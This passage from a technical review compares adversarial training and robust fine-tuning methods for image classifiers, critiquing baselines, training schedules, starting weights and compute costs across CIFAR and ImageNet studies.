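The CIFAR-10 baseline reuses earlier results. Its clean accuracy, robust accuracy and training time match, to the last digit, those Shafahi and colleagues reported for the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. The 5.9-point gain therefore comes from comparing two different networks, and the training times probably come from different machines.

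The 2017 network was also trained without early stopping, and when Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment, training to the end made the result about 8 points worse. Fine-tuning for ten epochs with a rapidly falling learning rate avoids most of that loss, so much of the 5.9-point difference may come from shorter training. Jeddi and colleagues could have checked this by running their schedule from random weights or by stopping the baseline early, but they report neither.

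Other from-scratch results suggest that a better baseline would have been more robust than the fine-tuned network. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 54.1% robust accuracy for a WideResNet-34-10 trained with PGD, under a harder test with 50 steps and ten restarts. Training took 998 minutes, less than natural training and fine-tuning together. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports 53.5% under 50-step PGD for the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture that Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned, after 8.5 hours of training from scratch with PGD-10. That is about as long as the ten epochs of fine-tuning alone, though again the hardware may differ.

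The clean accuracy of these two networks was 85.3% and 85.0%, about 3 points below the fine-tuned network. On CIFAR-100, the gaps in clean and robust accuracy were both larger. The WideResNet-34-10 had 61.9% clean and 26.6% robust accuracy, compared with 68.2% and 23.3% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a naturally trained network for ten epochs therefore seems to preserve clean accuracy but make the network somewhat less robust.

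Jeddi and colleagues tested their fine-tuned networks only with PGD, which they took to be the strongest gradient-based attack, so the networks' true robustness is uncertain. The likely drop under AutoAttack depends on how a network was trained. For the WideResNet-28-10 trained from scratch with PGD, Huang and colleagues measured 51.3% under AutoAttack, only 2.3 points below the PGD result. Mehouachi and Jabari saw a drop from 51.3% to 42.4% with the same type of network after one-step training. A network fine-tuned on PGD examples would probably lose closer to 2 points than 9.

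Even without any drop, the CIFAR-100 result is modest by later standards. Lin reports 23.8% accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18 trained from scratch with PGD-10, which is slightly higher than the much wider fine-tuned network's accuracy under the weaker test.

### Switching to adversarial images in the middle of a run

In the same year, Gupta, Dube and Verma proposed delayed adversarial training in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*. Their method starts training on clean images and switches to PGD examples partway through. Kurakin and colleagues had also started with clean images in 2016, partly for convenience, but Gupta and colleagues did so because they suspected that adversarial examples generated early in training are useless.

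Researchers trained a WideResNet-28-10 with PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 and saved its weights along the way. They then used the saved weights to make adversarial test images and tested the finished network on them. It classified images made with early weights almost as well as clean ones. The images became much harder to classify around the first cut in the learning rate, when the weights started to settle. Like stored images, early examples exploit weaknesses that training soon removes anyway, but they take as much computation to make as later ones.

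Their training program switches to adversarial images automatically, once the loss on clean training images is within a set percentage of its average over the last few epochs. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent, with a ten-step PGD test at a limit of 8. The hours cover the whole run, including the clean epochs.

| Training of WideResNet-28-10 | Clean | PGD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
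| adversarial throughout | 86.8 | 48.5 | 14.7 |
| delayed | 87.9 | 49.7 | 7.8 |
| adversarial throughout, stopped early | 87.1 | 49.2 | 10.9 |
| delayed, stopped early | 87.9 | 53.6 | 4.1 |

A naturally trained network took 2.2 hours for the same 155 epochs. This and the other training times imply that the switch to adversarial images came at about epoch 85 and that both early-stopped runs ended near epoch 115. The best network therefore trained on adversarial images for only about 30 epochs. Its counterpart, which trained on them for all 115 epochs, was 4.4 points less robust, as one would expect if long adversarial training causes robust overfitting.

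The gain may be partly due to a weak baseline. The stopping rule uses the loss on clean test images, so it can easily miss the epoch with the highest robust accuracy, and the 49.2% is well below the 53.5% that Huang and colleagues reached from scratch. With early stopping, an 18-layer ResNet reached 40.6% without the delay and 41.1% with it, and a 50-layer ResNet reached 42.3% without it and 41.6% with it. All four figures are far below the 53% that Rice and colleagues reached with an 18-layer ResNet. The time saving is more convincing, since it was between 53% and 64% for all three networks with early stopping.

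Gupta and colleagues also checked the delayed network from the full-length run for gradient masking. Its accuracy was lower on PGD examples made with its own gradients (49.7%) than on those made against a separately trained copy (65.7%), as expected without gradient masking.

#### Can the first phase run to the end?

Gupta and colleagues tried switching from natural to adversarial training at six points between epochs 55 and 120. The learning rate was first cut after epoch 100, and switching before that cut worked at least as well as adversarial training throughout. Switching at epoch 102 or 120 gave worse clean and robust accuracy. They concluded that a fully trained natural network cannot serve as the first phase, although Jeddi and colleagues used one that way.

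The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on the learning rate after the switch. By epoch 102, Gupta and colleagues had cut the rate from 0.1 to 0.01, and three epochs later they cut it to 0.001. The weights could no longer move far enough to adapt to adversarial images. Jeddi and colleagues instead started a new schedule, in which the rate first rises. Gupta and colleagues also attribute their poor results to the cuts, but they didn't test switching late and raising the learning rate again.

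### Random and natural starting weights on ImageNet

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) has the cleanest comparison of starting weights. Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T, a small modern relative of ResNet, for 50 epochs with a two-step attack at a limit of 4. One run started from random weights and the other from the weights of a published network trained only on clean ImageNet images. Both runs used the same attack and the same images for adversarial training. From each run, they kept the checkpoint that was most robust on separate validation images. Accuracy is in percent, and each row after the first adds one change to the row above.

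| Training of ConvNeXt-T | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| random weights | 64.0 | 37.1 |
| naturally trained weights | 69.4 | 41.6 |
| heavy augmentation | 71.0 | 46.5 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

Starting from naturally trained weights added 5.4 points of clean accuracy and 4.5 points of robust accuracy. With a slightly different first stage, in which two small convolutional layers replace a single coarse one, the gains were 4.9 and 4.6 points. In a ConvNeXt that keeps the same resolution in all its blocks, they were 7.5 and 7.2 points. Singh and colleagues say that such constant-resolution networks are harder to train, which fits their explanation that a low loss on clean images helps in the early stages of adversarial training.

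In Singh and colleagues' experiment, starting from naturally trained weights added 4.5 points of robust accuracy on its own and also made heavy augmentation usable. This augmentation, which distorts, blends and partly erases the training images, added 4.9 points. When they tried it from random weights, training failed.

Extending the adversarial stage from 50 to 300 epochs also added 2.1 points, whereas Jeddi and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 that more training did harm. ImageNet has far more images, and heavy augmentation varies them further, so overfitting was probably a smaller problem. Singh and colleagues write that earlier attempts at short fine-tuning, including the one by Jeddi and colleagues, did not match full adversarial training.

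#### The cost of the natural weights

Singh and colleagues measure training compute in forward and backward passes per training image. Fifty epochs with two attack steps take $50 \times 3 = 150$ passes. They compare this with an earlier ConvNeXt-T by other researchers, which took 220 passes and reached 44.4%. Their own network with a natural start and heavy augmentation scored 2.1 points higher. A version with the modified first stage reached 46.4% with one attack step and 100 passes.

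Like the 486 minutes, these figures leave out the natural training. The modified networks first went through 100 epochs of natural training, which brings their total to 200 passes instead of 100. Even that leaves out the training that produced the published weights from which most of their layers started. Natural training of a ConvNeXt on ImageNet usually lasts 300 epochs, so the total for a run of 150 passes would be around 450. The claim that the new recipe needs less than half the training compute is therefore true only for someone who already has the natural weights.

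The run from random weights was also a weak baseline. The earlier 44.4% came from a better recipe, apparently without natural pre-training, and was 7.3 points more robust than that run and 2.8 points more robust than the run with natural weights and no heavy augmentation. The experiment establishes that natural weights help under a fixed recipe, but it doesn't compare the best results possible with and without them for equal computation. That comparison would need a lot more computation, and the whole study already took about 20,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

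### Pre-training on more images

Jeddi and colleagues report a large gain on ImageNet from starting with a better network. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on around a billion additional images, many with unreliable labels or none. After the same ten epochs on ImageNet, it reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy, 5.0 and 7.5 points more than the ordinary ResNet-50. Its robust accuracy was also 5.5 points higher than that of a network trained from scratch with PGD on ImageNet alone.

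On CIFAR-10, Jeddi and colleagues added 500,000 images, labeled by a classifier, to natural training. Fine-tuning on the original 50,000 images then gave 52.8% robust accuracy, compared with 51.7% without the extra images. Rice and colleagues had used the same number of additional images during adversarial training, and the robust accuracy of their best checkpoint rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. The networks differ, but extra images seem to help much more when they are used in adversarial training than when they are used only in natural training. Jeddi and colleagues considered adversarial training on the extra images impractical because of the computation it requires.

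Singh and colleagues found no such benefit when they replaced their natural starting weights with weights from a network first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with many more classes. ConvNeXt-T was 0.2 points more robust than with the ordinary natural weights after 50 epochs of adversarial training, and 0.3 points less robust after 300.

The length of the adversarial stage may explain the disagreement. Ten epochs at a low learning rate leave much of the starting network intact, including what it learned from a billion images, while 50 or 300 epochs leave time to replace what it learned. A limit of 2 also requires less change than a limit of 4. The experiments used different amounts of extra data as well, so they can't show which difference is responsible. They do suggest that the choice of starting network matters most when fine-tuning is short.

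### Starting from a network that is already robust

Fine-tuning can also adapt an adversarially trained network to a larger perturbation limit on the same task. Singh and colleagues took networks trained at a limit of 4 and fine-tuned them at a limit of 8 for 25 epochs, with a tenth of the usual peak learning rate. The largest, a ConvNeXt-B, reached 33.2% robust accuracy. The best earlier network, a transformer-based design trained from scratch at a limit of 8 for 110 epochs, reached 28.7%.

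Less than half of that lead existed before the fine-tuning. A ConvNeXt-B of the same design, trained for longer at a limit of 4, already had 30.4% robust accuracy at a limit of 8. Fine-tuning thus added roughly 3 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points.

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) also starts from robust networks. It fine-tunes five published CIFAR-10 networks for 20 epochs against an attacker whose limit applies on average, so the attacker can change some images more than others. Fine-tuning used only the original training images and improved robustness to this attack in all five networks. It also improved robustness under the usual per-image limit in the networks that had never used additional data.

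Fine-tuning worked best for some networks when it changed all the weights with a learning rate of 0.01, and for at least one when it changed only the last layer with a rate of 0.1. According to the paper, the method probably won't improve every network, particularly those trained on huge sets of synthetic images. Fine-tuning those networks on only the original 50,000 images gives them far less varied data than before.

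## Fine-tuning for a new task: naturally or robustly trained starting weights

Fine-tuning a naturally trained network on its original task is quick and tends to preserve clean accuracy. More often, though, people download a network trained on ImageNet to recognize something else, such as car models or bird species. They have to replace its last layer, which scores the wrong classes, with a new one that starts from random weights. The other layers can come from a naturally trained network or a robustly trained one. Naturally trained networks are far easier to find, so it matters how much robustness is lost by starting from one.

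### Adversarial pre-training on small ImageNet images

The early evidence favoured robustly trained weights. A 2018 study found that pre-training only speeds up training, and that networks trained from scratch catch up given enough time. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accepted this for clean accuracy but not for robustness. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They then fine-tuned all its weights on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a 20-step PGD test at a limit of 8.

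| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| adversarial, from scratch | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| adversarial pre-training, then fine-tuning | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The gain on CIFAR-10 is partly due to a weak baseline, the same 2017 result that Jeddi and colleagues used. Under AutoAttack, RobustBench lists the pre-trained network at 54.9%. Huang and colleagues reached 51.3% by training the same architecture from scratch, so 3 to 4 points is a more realistic estimate of the benefit.

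The pretraining data did not need to include similar objects. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to those in CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of a smaller network fell by only 1.0 point. Training only the new last layer on adversarial examples gave robust accuracies of 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than the baselines trained from scratch. The filters learned from ImageNet were therefore also robust on CIFAR images.

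They write that natural pre-training did not provide substantial robustness, but they give no figures. Five epochs at a low learning rate may have been too few, since Jeddi and colleagues later succeeded with ten. However, Jeddi and colleagues started from weights naturally trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

### Training all the weights or only the last layers

*Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared natural and adversarial pre-training. The pre-training was self-supervised, meaning the network learned from images without class labels. Depending on the version, it had to work out how far an image had been rotated, find the right order for shuffled pieces or, in a task called Selfie, choose the patch that belonged in a gap. Pre-training and fine-tuning both used CIFAR-10 images, so fine-tuning changed the task but not the data.

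They copied the pre-trained weights into the first three blocks of a ResNet-50 and started the later layers from random weights. In partial fine-tuning, they kept the copied weights fixed. These are the results with the rotation task, in percent, under a 20-step PGD test at a limit of 8.

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all weights, adversarial | 84.7 | 47.2 |
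| natural | all weights, adversarial | 86.7 | 51.0 |
| adversarial | all weights, adversarial | 85.7 | 50.4 |
| adversarial | later layers, adversarial | 82.3 | 45.1 |
| adversarial | later layers, natural | 86.8 | 18.2 |
| adversarial | all weights, natural | 94.8 | 0.0 |

Fine-tuning all the weights on clean images removed the robustness gained in pre-training. When all the weights were fine-tuned on adversarial examples, adversarial and natural pre-training led to similar robust accuracy. Adversarial pre-training was 0.6 points better with Selfie, 0.6 worse with rotation and 1.3 worse with shuffled pieces.

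Chen and colleagues concluded that adversarial pre-training mainly speeds up fine-tuning, because the best checkpoints came at epochs 46 to 50, compared with epoch 99 with training from scratch. But natural pre-training was about as fast, with best checkpoints at epochs 45 to 60. They also chose checkpoints by clean accuracy. The checkpoint trained from scratch came 49 epochs after the last learning-rate cut, when robust overfitting is likely, so the table probably overstates the benefit of both kinds of pre-training.

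Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, had already made a similar comparison in which the dataset actually changed. They trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, either naturally or with PGD-7, and transferred it to CIFAR-10. In adversarial training, half the images in each batch were clean. The table shows the results of fine-tuning different parts of the network with PGD-7 at a limit of about 8.

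| Training on CIFAR-100 | Weights fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all, from scratch | 83.9 | 36.1 |
| natural | last layer | 52.2 | 0.0 |
| natural | last block | 60.8 | 1.0 |
| natural | all | 81.5 | 39.2 |
| PGD | last layer | 61.3 | 20.3 |
| PGD | last block | 81.3 | 39.1 |
| PGD | all | 82.6 | 41.3 |

Davchev and colleagues emphasize that the last row is 5.2 points better than training from scratch. Starting from naturally trained weights already gives 3.1 of those points. Starting from robustly trained weights adds only the other 2.1, which is a small difference when there are no repeated runs to show how much results vary. When only the last block was fine-tuned, however, robustly trained starting weights did 38 points better than naturally trained ones.

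Frozen layers can limit the robustness that fine-tuning achieves. Suppose a frozen filter responds with 5 to cats and 3 to dogs, and a permitted perturbation can change that response by 4. An attacker can then lower the response to a cat to 1, below the response to a real dog, so no weight in the last layer can make this filter reliable under attack. Fine-tuning has to change the filter itself, which is possible only if its weights are not frozen.

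Fine-tuning on clean images again destroyed robustness when it changed all the weights. When it changed only the last block of a PGD-trained network, accuracy was 12.5% under PGD and 81.6% on PGD examples made against a naturally trained network. The second figure is high mainly because such examples transfer poorly to robust networks. Source training with FGSM helped little in any combination, and no transferred network trained on FGSM examples at any stage exceeded 2.9% accuracy under PGD.

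### When fine-tuning stalls

These experiments used CIFAR-10, which has ten quite different classes and 5,000 training images for each. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) tested naturally trained weights on five harder datasets with far fewer images. Four require telling similar classes apart: 100 aircraft variants, 196 car models, 200 bird species (CUB) and 120 dog breeds. The fifth, Caltech, has 257 categories of varied objects.

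All the weights of six networks were fine-tuned for 50 epochs with seven steps of APGD, the adaptive-step version of PGD that AutoAttack also uses. At a fixed perturbation limit of 4, a ResNet-50 reached only 4.2% clean accuracy on Cars and 8.4% on Aircraft, where guessing would give about 0.5% and 1%. On Caltech, the same procedure gave 67.5% clean and 40.0% robust accuracy.

A similar problem occurred with two transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Fine-tuning them at a limit of just 1 could lower clean accuracy by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

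To find out what was going wrong, Ngnawé and colleagues measured clean accuracy on validation images after every epoch. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy began to rise almost at once. With adversarial fine-tuning at a limit of 4, it stayed near zero until about epoch 10 on Caltech, about epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. They defined the delay as the time until accuracy first exceeded 5%, and found that the absolute correlation between this delay and the loss in final accuracy was above 0.9.

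This correlation follows partly from the definition, since a network that ends below 5% counts as not having started to learn. The delay is still a plausible cause of low accuracy. The learning rate falls towards zero along a cosine curve, and by epoch 37, the average end of the delay, it is about a sixth of its peak. A network that starts learning then has little chance to catch up.

During the delay, the clean and adversarial losses were nearly equal and hardly fell. This would happen if the network gave almost the same scores to every image, which would make it hard to attack but useless as a classifier. Mądry and colleagues had seen this in their smallest MNIST networks. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the gradients of the two losses point in conflicting directions near naturally trained weights, so a full-strength attack distorts useful features before the network can adapt them to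 the new classes.

### Raising the limit during fine-tuning

Their remedy is to start with clean images and increase the limit gradually. In epoch $t$, the attack uses the limit $\alpha(t)\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the final limit and

$$\alpha(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for } t < T_1 \\[2pt] \dfrac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1} & \text{for } T_1 \le t < T_2 \\[2pt] 1 & \text{for } t \ge T_2. \end{cases}$$

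They set $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$ for all networks and datasets. With a final limit of 8, the limit stays at 0 until epoch 12, reaches 3.2 at epoch 22 and is 8 from epoch 37. They based both settings on one transformer's runs on Aircraft, where ordinary fine-tuning had reached 90% of its final accuracy by epoch 11. Skipping the attack while the limit is 0 would also reduce computation by about a fifth.

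The table gives clean and robust accuracy in percent for two convolutional networks at a final limit of 4, tested with ten steps of APGD. ConvNeXt-B is the larger of the two, and its natural training also used a larger version of ImageNet.

| Network and limit | Aircraft | Cars | CUB | Dogs | Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fixed | 8.4 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 2.9 | 49.2 / 19.4 | 57.1 / 19.8 | 67.5 / 40.0 |
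| ResNet-50, rising | 53.1 / 11.1 | 70.0 / 19.3 | 70.1 / 19.6 | 69.1 / 15.9 | 76.6 / 34.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B, fixed | 7.6 / 4.5 | 69.6 / 43.2 | 76.3 / 47.1 | 68.9 / 31.6 | 83.3 / 61.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, rising | 78.4 / 38.0 | 88.9 / 57.7 | 85.2 / 45.0 | 78.4 / 26.3 | 89.4 / 61.5 |

The rising limit greatly improved both clean and robust accuracy where fine-tuning at a fixed limit had stalled. When the fixed limit had worked reasonably well, the rising limit usually raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. On Caltech, for example, the ResNet-50 gained 9.1 points of clean accuracy and lost 5.3 points of robust accuracy. ConvNeXt-B on Cars was an exception, since the rising limit improved both even though the fixed limit had worked fairly well.

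Across six networks and five datasets, the fixed limit gave higher robust accuracy than the rising limit in 9 of 30 cases at a limit of 4, and in 2 of 30 at a limit of 8. At 8, fine-tuning with a fixed limit failed in almost all cases except on Caltech. On Cars, ConvNeXt-B reached 5.3% clean and 2.6% robust accuracy with the fixed limit, compared with 85.6% and 35.9% with the rising limit.

#### Why the increase has to be gradual

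The clean epochs alone don't solve the problem. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained Swin, a transformer, on clean images of cars and switched to attacks with a limit of 4 at epoch 12, its clean accuracy fell to 1.9% by the end of training. A sudden strong attack can also destroy what the network has learned, so the late start can't be the whole explanation, since Swin had already learned the task by epoch 12.

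Gupta and colleagues switched abruptly from clean to adversarial images on CIFAR-10 without such a collapse. One difference is that, with batches of 128, an epoch contains about 47 updates on CUB and 391 on CIFAR-10, so 50 epochs on CUB contain about as many updates as six on CIFAR-10. A network that needs two or three thousand updates to recover from the switch has time to do so on CIFAR-10 but not on the smaller datasets.

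Raising the limit from epoch 5 to epoch 25, instead of using the recommended settings, increased the Swin network's robust accuracy on Cars from 43.2% to 48.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 84.7% to 81.1%. Drawing the limit at random for each epoch worked much worse on hard datasets, because some early epochs had a strong attack. On Aircraft, it gave Swin 30.1% clean accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the gradual increase.

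Ngnawé and colleagues ran AutoAttack only for Swin on Cars and Aircraft. It lowered the robust accuracy of the networks trained with the rising limit by only about 1 point, which is evidence against gradient masking. The convolutional networks' robust accuracy was measured with APGD instead.

### What expected robustness rewards

Judged by robust accuracy alone, the rising limit sometimes does worse. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore also average accuracy over all limits from zero to the target and call the result expected robustness:

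$$\text{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon} \text{Acc}_s \, ds,$$

where $\text{Acc}_s$ is accuracy under attack at a limit of $s$. They estimate it from tests at whole-number limits. For a target of 4, this gives

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_0}{2} + \text{Acc}_1 + \text{Acc}_2 + \text{Acc}_3 + \frac{\text{Acc}_4}{2}\right).$$

The rising limit improved this measure for every naturally trained network on every dataset, at both limits. For the ResNet-50 on Caltech, the measure rose from 53.7% to 55.7% even though robust accuracy at the full limit fell. If accuracy falls linearly as the attack grows stronger, the measure is the average of clean and robust accuracy, so a point of clean accuracy counts as much as a point of robust accuracy. The two Caltech figures are almost exactly such averages.

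When accuracy doesn't decline in a straight line, the measure can be higher for a network that fails completely at the full limit than for one that doesn't. Suppose one network has accuracies of 90, 60, 30, 10 and 0% at limits 0 to 4, and another has 45, 40, 35, 30 and 25%. The first scores 36.3% and the second 35%, although only the second classifies any attacked images correctly at a limit of 4.

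Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the measure is realistic because some inputs are altered and others are not. That is a good reason for counting clean accuracy but a weaker one for weighting all limits equally, because an attacker who can change each pixel value by 4 has little reason to change it by only 1. A test that combined clean images with full-strength attacks, in proportions suited to the application, would be more realistic. Ngnawé and colleagues do allow other weightings and offer the uniform one as a default when the application is unknown.

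### The claim that robust pre-training is indispensable

In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) called robust pre-training indispensable for robustness on a new task. They based this on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned for 60 epochs with PGD-10 at a fixed limit of 8. The robustly trained weights came from adversarial training on ImageNet at a limit of 4. Each cell gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under ten-step PGD.

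| Starting weights | Caltech | CUB | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 49.0 / 31.8 | 12.4 / 3.7 | 7.3 / 3.6 |
| naturally trained | 64.7 / 39.9 | 53.3 / 19.7 | 42.0 / 13.3 |
| robustly trained | 75.9 / 48.4 | 65.7 / 26.6 | 60.1 / 19.8 |

The robustly trained weights beat the naturally trained ones by 6 to 9 points of robust accuracy and 11 to 18 points of clean accuracy. Calling them "indispensable" is too strong, though, because the naturally trained weights reached 67% to 82% of their robust accuracy and did far better than random weights.

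The limit used in pre-training made a fairly small difference. For CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had been pre-trained at limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Their accuracy under AutoAttack at a limit of 8 was 24.8%, 25.8%, 23.5% and 27.7%, respectively. Even pre-training at a limit of 1 came within 3 points of the best result.

To keep more of the starting network's robustness, Liu and colleagues run half of each batch with the batch normalization statistics from pre-training and half with new ones. Both halves update the same weights. This method raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points and robust accuracy by 1.2 points on average over five datasets.

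Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, made the stronger case for robust weights, but mostly for methods that leave much of the network unchanged. They fine-tuned two transformers on CIFAR-10 and Caltech with PGD-7 at a fixed limit of 8. With naturally trained starting weights, training only the last layer gave less than 5% robust accuracy on both datasets, and every method that trained only a small number of weights stayed below 20% on Caltech. Training all the weights worked best from this start, as Davchev and colleagues had found for convolutional networks.

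When the starting weights were robustly trained, training only the last layer was the most robust method on Caltech, because it leaves the robust features intact. For one of the transformers, adversarial fine-tuning of the last layer alone contributed only 13% of the final robustness, and pre-training contributed the rest. Adversarial fine-tuning contributed 99% when all the weights were trained.

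Hua and colleagues therefore train the last layer on adversarial examples first and then fine-tune the rest of the network. This added an average of 3.9 points of clean accuracy and 2.4 points of robust accuracy compared with starting from a random last layer. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) argues that two rounds of adversarial fine-tuning take too much computation and tests FGSM as a faster attack for them.

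### Why the same start gave different results

Ngnawé and colleagues present the rising limit as a way to make natural weights useful without robust pre-training. Their ResNet-50 results are much less impressive next to those of Liu and colleagues, who used natural weights at a fixed limit. Both groups report results at a limit of 8, with clean accuracy first.

| Fine-tuning from natural weights | Caltech | CUB | Dogs |
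|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fixed limit | 64.7 / 39.9 | 53.3 / 19.7 | 42.0 / 13.3 |
| Ngnawé and colleagues, fixed limit | 53.6 / 26.8 | 30.9 / 8.3 | 27.1 / 7.0 |
| Ngnawé and colleagues, rising limit | 67.6 / 23.0 | 59.5 / 8.7 | 50.9 / 6.9 |

With a fixed limit, the earlier study's results were better on all six figures. Its models were also far more robust than the later study's models with a rising limit, by 17 points on Caltech and 11 on CUB. The APGD test is slightly harder than ordinary PGD, but Croce and Hein found the difference to be small on average. The two groups also used different natural weights and may have divided the images differently.

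The training settings are a likelier explanation. Liu and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to all weights, and searched a grid of learning rates. Ngnawé and colleagues used AdamW, a relative of Adam, and chose its settings by clean accuracy in a search limited to 30 minutes. Their search also stops weak runs early, so it is poorly suited to a procedure that may show no progress for 25 epochs. They tuned the settings for the fixed limit and reused them for the rising one, so the comparison is not biased towards the rising limit. But better settings might have avoided some of the stalls that the rising limit is meant to prevent.

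Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, give direct evidence that the optimizer can matter this much. They trained Swin on CIFAR-10 from natural weights at a limit of 8 and cut the learning rate in steps. With AdamW, accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing, while with SGD it reached 83.4% on clean images and 46.9% under AutoAttack. AdamW worked with a different learning-rate schedule, so the failure came from combining AdamW with the stepped schedule.

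Their main result is that starting ViT-B, another transformer, from weights trained naturally on ImageNet instead of random ones raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points. From random weights, the network reached only about 30% robust accuracy even on its training images, whereas Mądry and colleagues' wide convolutional network had reached 100%. Natural starting weights therefore solve a problem that is mostly specific to transformers. Pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet gave no further benefit.

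This is consistent with the two 2023 studies, because Mo and colleagues compared natural weights with random ones, not robust ones. They also fine-tuned every weight on ten easily distinguished classes with plenty of images. Hua and colleagues got their worst results with most of the network frozen, and Ngnawé and colleagues got their worst results on small datasets with very similar classes.

### Robust weights against natural weights from more data

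Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robustly trained networks. For ResNet-50 at a limit of 4, robust weights with a fixed limit gave robust accuracy of 41.8% on Aircraft, 45.8% on Cars and 48.8% on Caltech, compared with at best 11.1%, 19.3% and 40.0% from natural weights under either schedule. The rising limit therefore recovered much of the clean accuracy but far less of the robustness.

The gap is smaller for ConvNeXt-B, and in one case reversed. The table includes a version whose natural weights come from CLIP, which trains a network to match images with their captions. Those weights were trained on about two billion captioned images.

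| ConvNeXt-B, starting weights and limit | Aircraft | Cars | Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|
| natural, rising | 78.4 / 38.0 | 88.9 / 57.7 | 89.4 / 61.5 |
| natural (CLIP), fixed | 3.1 / 2.5 | 2.8 / 1.6 | 61.8 / 42.1 |
| natural (CLIP), rising | 81.7 / 50.7 | 90.9 / 74.1 | 81.2 / 52.7 |
| robust, fixed | 78.3 / 62.0 | 86.1 / 68.4 | 85.2 / 67.1 |
| robust, rising | 80.2 / 49.7 | 88.4 / 63.9 | 87.9 / 66.9 |

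On Cars, the CLIP weights with a rising limit gave 4.8 points more clean accuracy and 5.7 points more robust accuracy than the robust weights. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that robust pre-training is necessary. Hua and colleagues found that CLIP weights didn't help, but they used a fixed limit, and the CLIP network also failed here with a fixed limit.

On the other two datasets, the robust weights stayed 11 and 14 points ahead of the CLIP weights in robust accuracy. The robust weights were also trained on much less data, only the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. With robust weights, the rising limit lowered robust accuracy on all three datasets, by up to 12 points on Aircraft, so it is mainly useful when fine-tuning starts from a network that isn't robust yet.

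## One-step against iterative attacks in fine-tuning: a 2025 comparison

Starting from robust weights shortens training, but every epoch of fine-tuning still requires an attack on every image. Most fine-tuning studies use iterative attacks because one-step training from scratch can end in catastrophic overfitting. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), Zhao and Bagchi tested whether FGSM is safer when training starts from robust weights. At the usual perturbation limits, FGSM fine-tuning took a quarter as long as PGD-7 fine-tuning, and robustness was on average less than 2 points lower. However, they fine-tuned only transformers.

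### What the attack costs in fine-tuning

Zhao and Bagchi started from Swin-B and ViT-B, two transformers that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at a limit of 4. Ordinary fine-tuning of Swin-B on Caltech for 40 epochs took 2.26 hours when all the weights changed and 0.71 hours when only the last layer did. With PGD-7, these times rose to 13.50 and 11.98 hours, so the attack added about 11 hours either way. Freezing weights hardly reduces this added time, because the attack needs the gradient with respect to the pixels, and back-propagation has to pass through every layer to reach them.

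Each of the seven steps in PGD-7 took about 1.6 hours, 71% of the time of ordinary full fine-tuning. This is close to the three quarters calculated from Shafahi and colleagues' timings for training from scratch. Full fine-tuning with FGSM, which needs only one such step, took 3.9 hours. PGD-7 took 3.5 times as long as FGSM when all the weights were trained and 5.1 times as long when only the last layer was.

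### Full and partial fine-tuning

Zhao and Bagchi compared four ways of fine-tuning, which differ in the weights they change:

- Full fine-tuning changes all the weights.
- Last-layer training, also called linear probing, changes only the new layer that computes the class scores.
- BitFit changes the last layer and the biases, which are the constants that units add to their weighted sums.
- Adapters are small new layers inserted into the frozen network. Each one compresses the features to an eighth of their number and expands them again. Training changes the adapters and the last layer.

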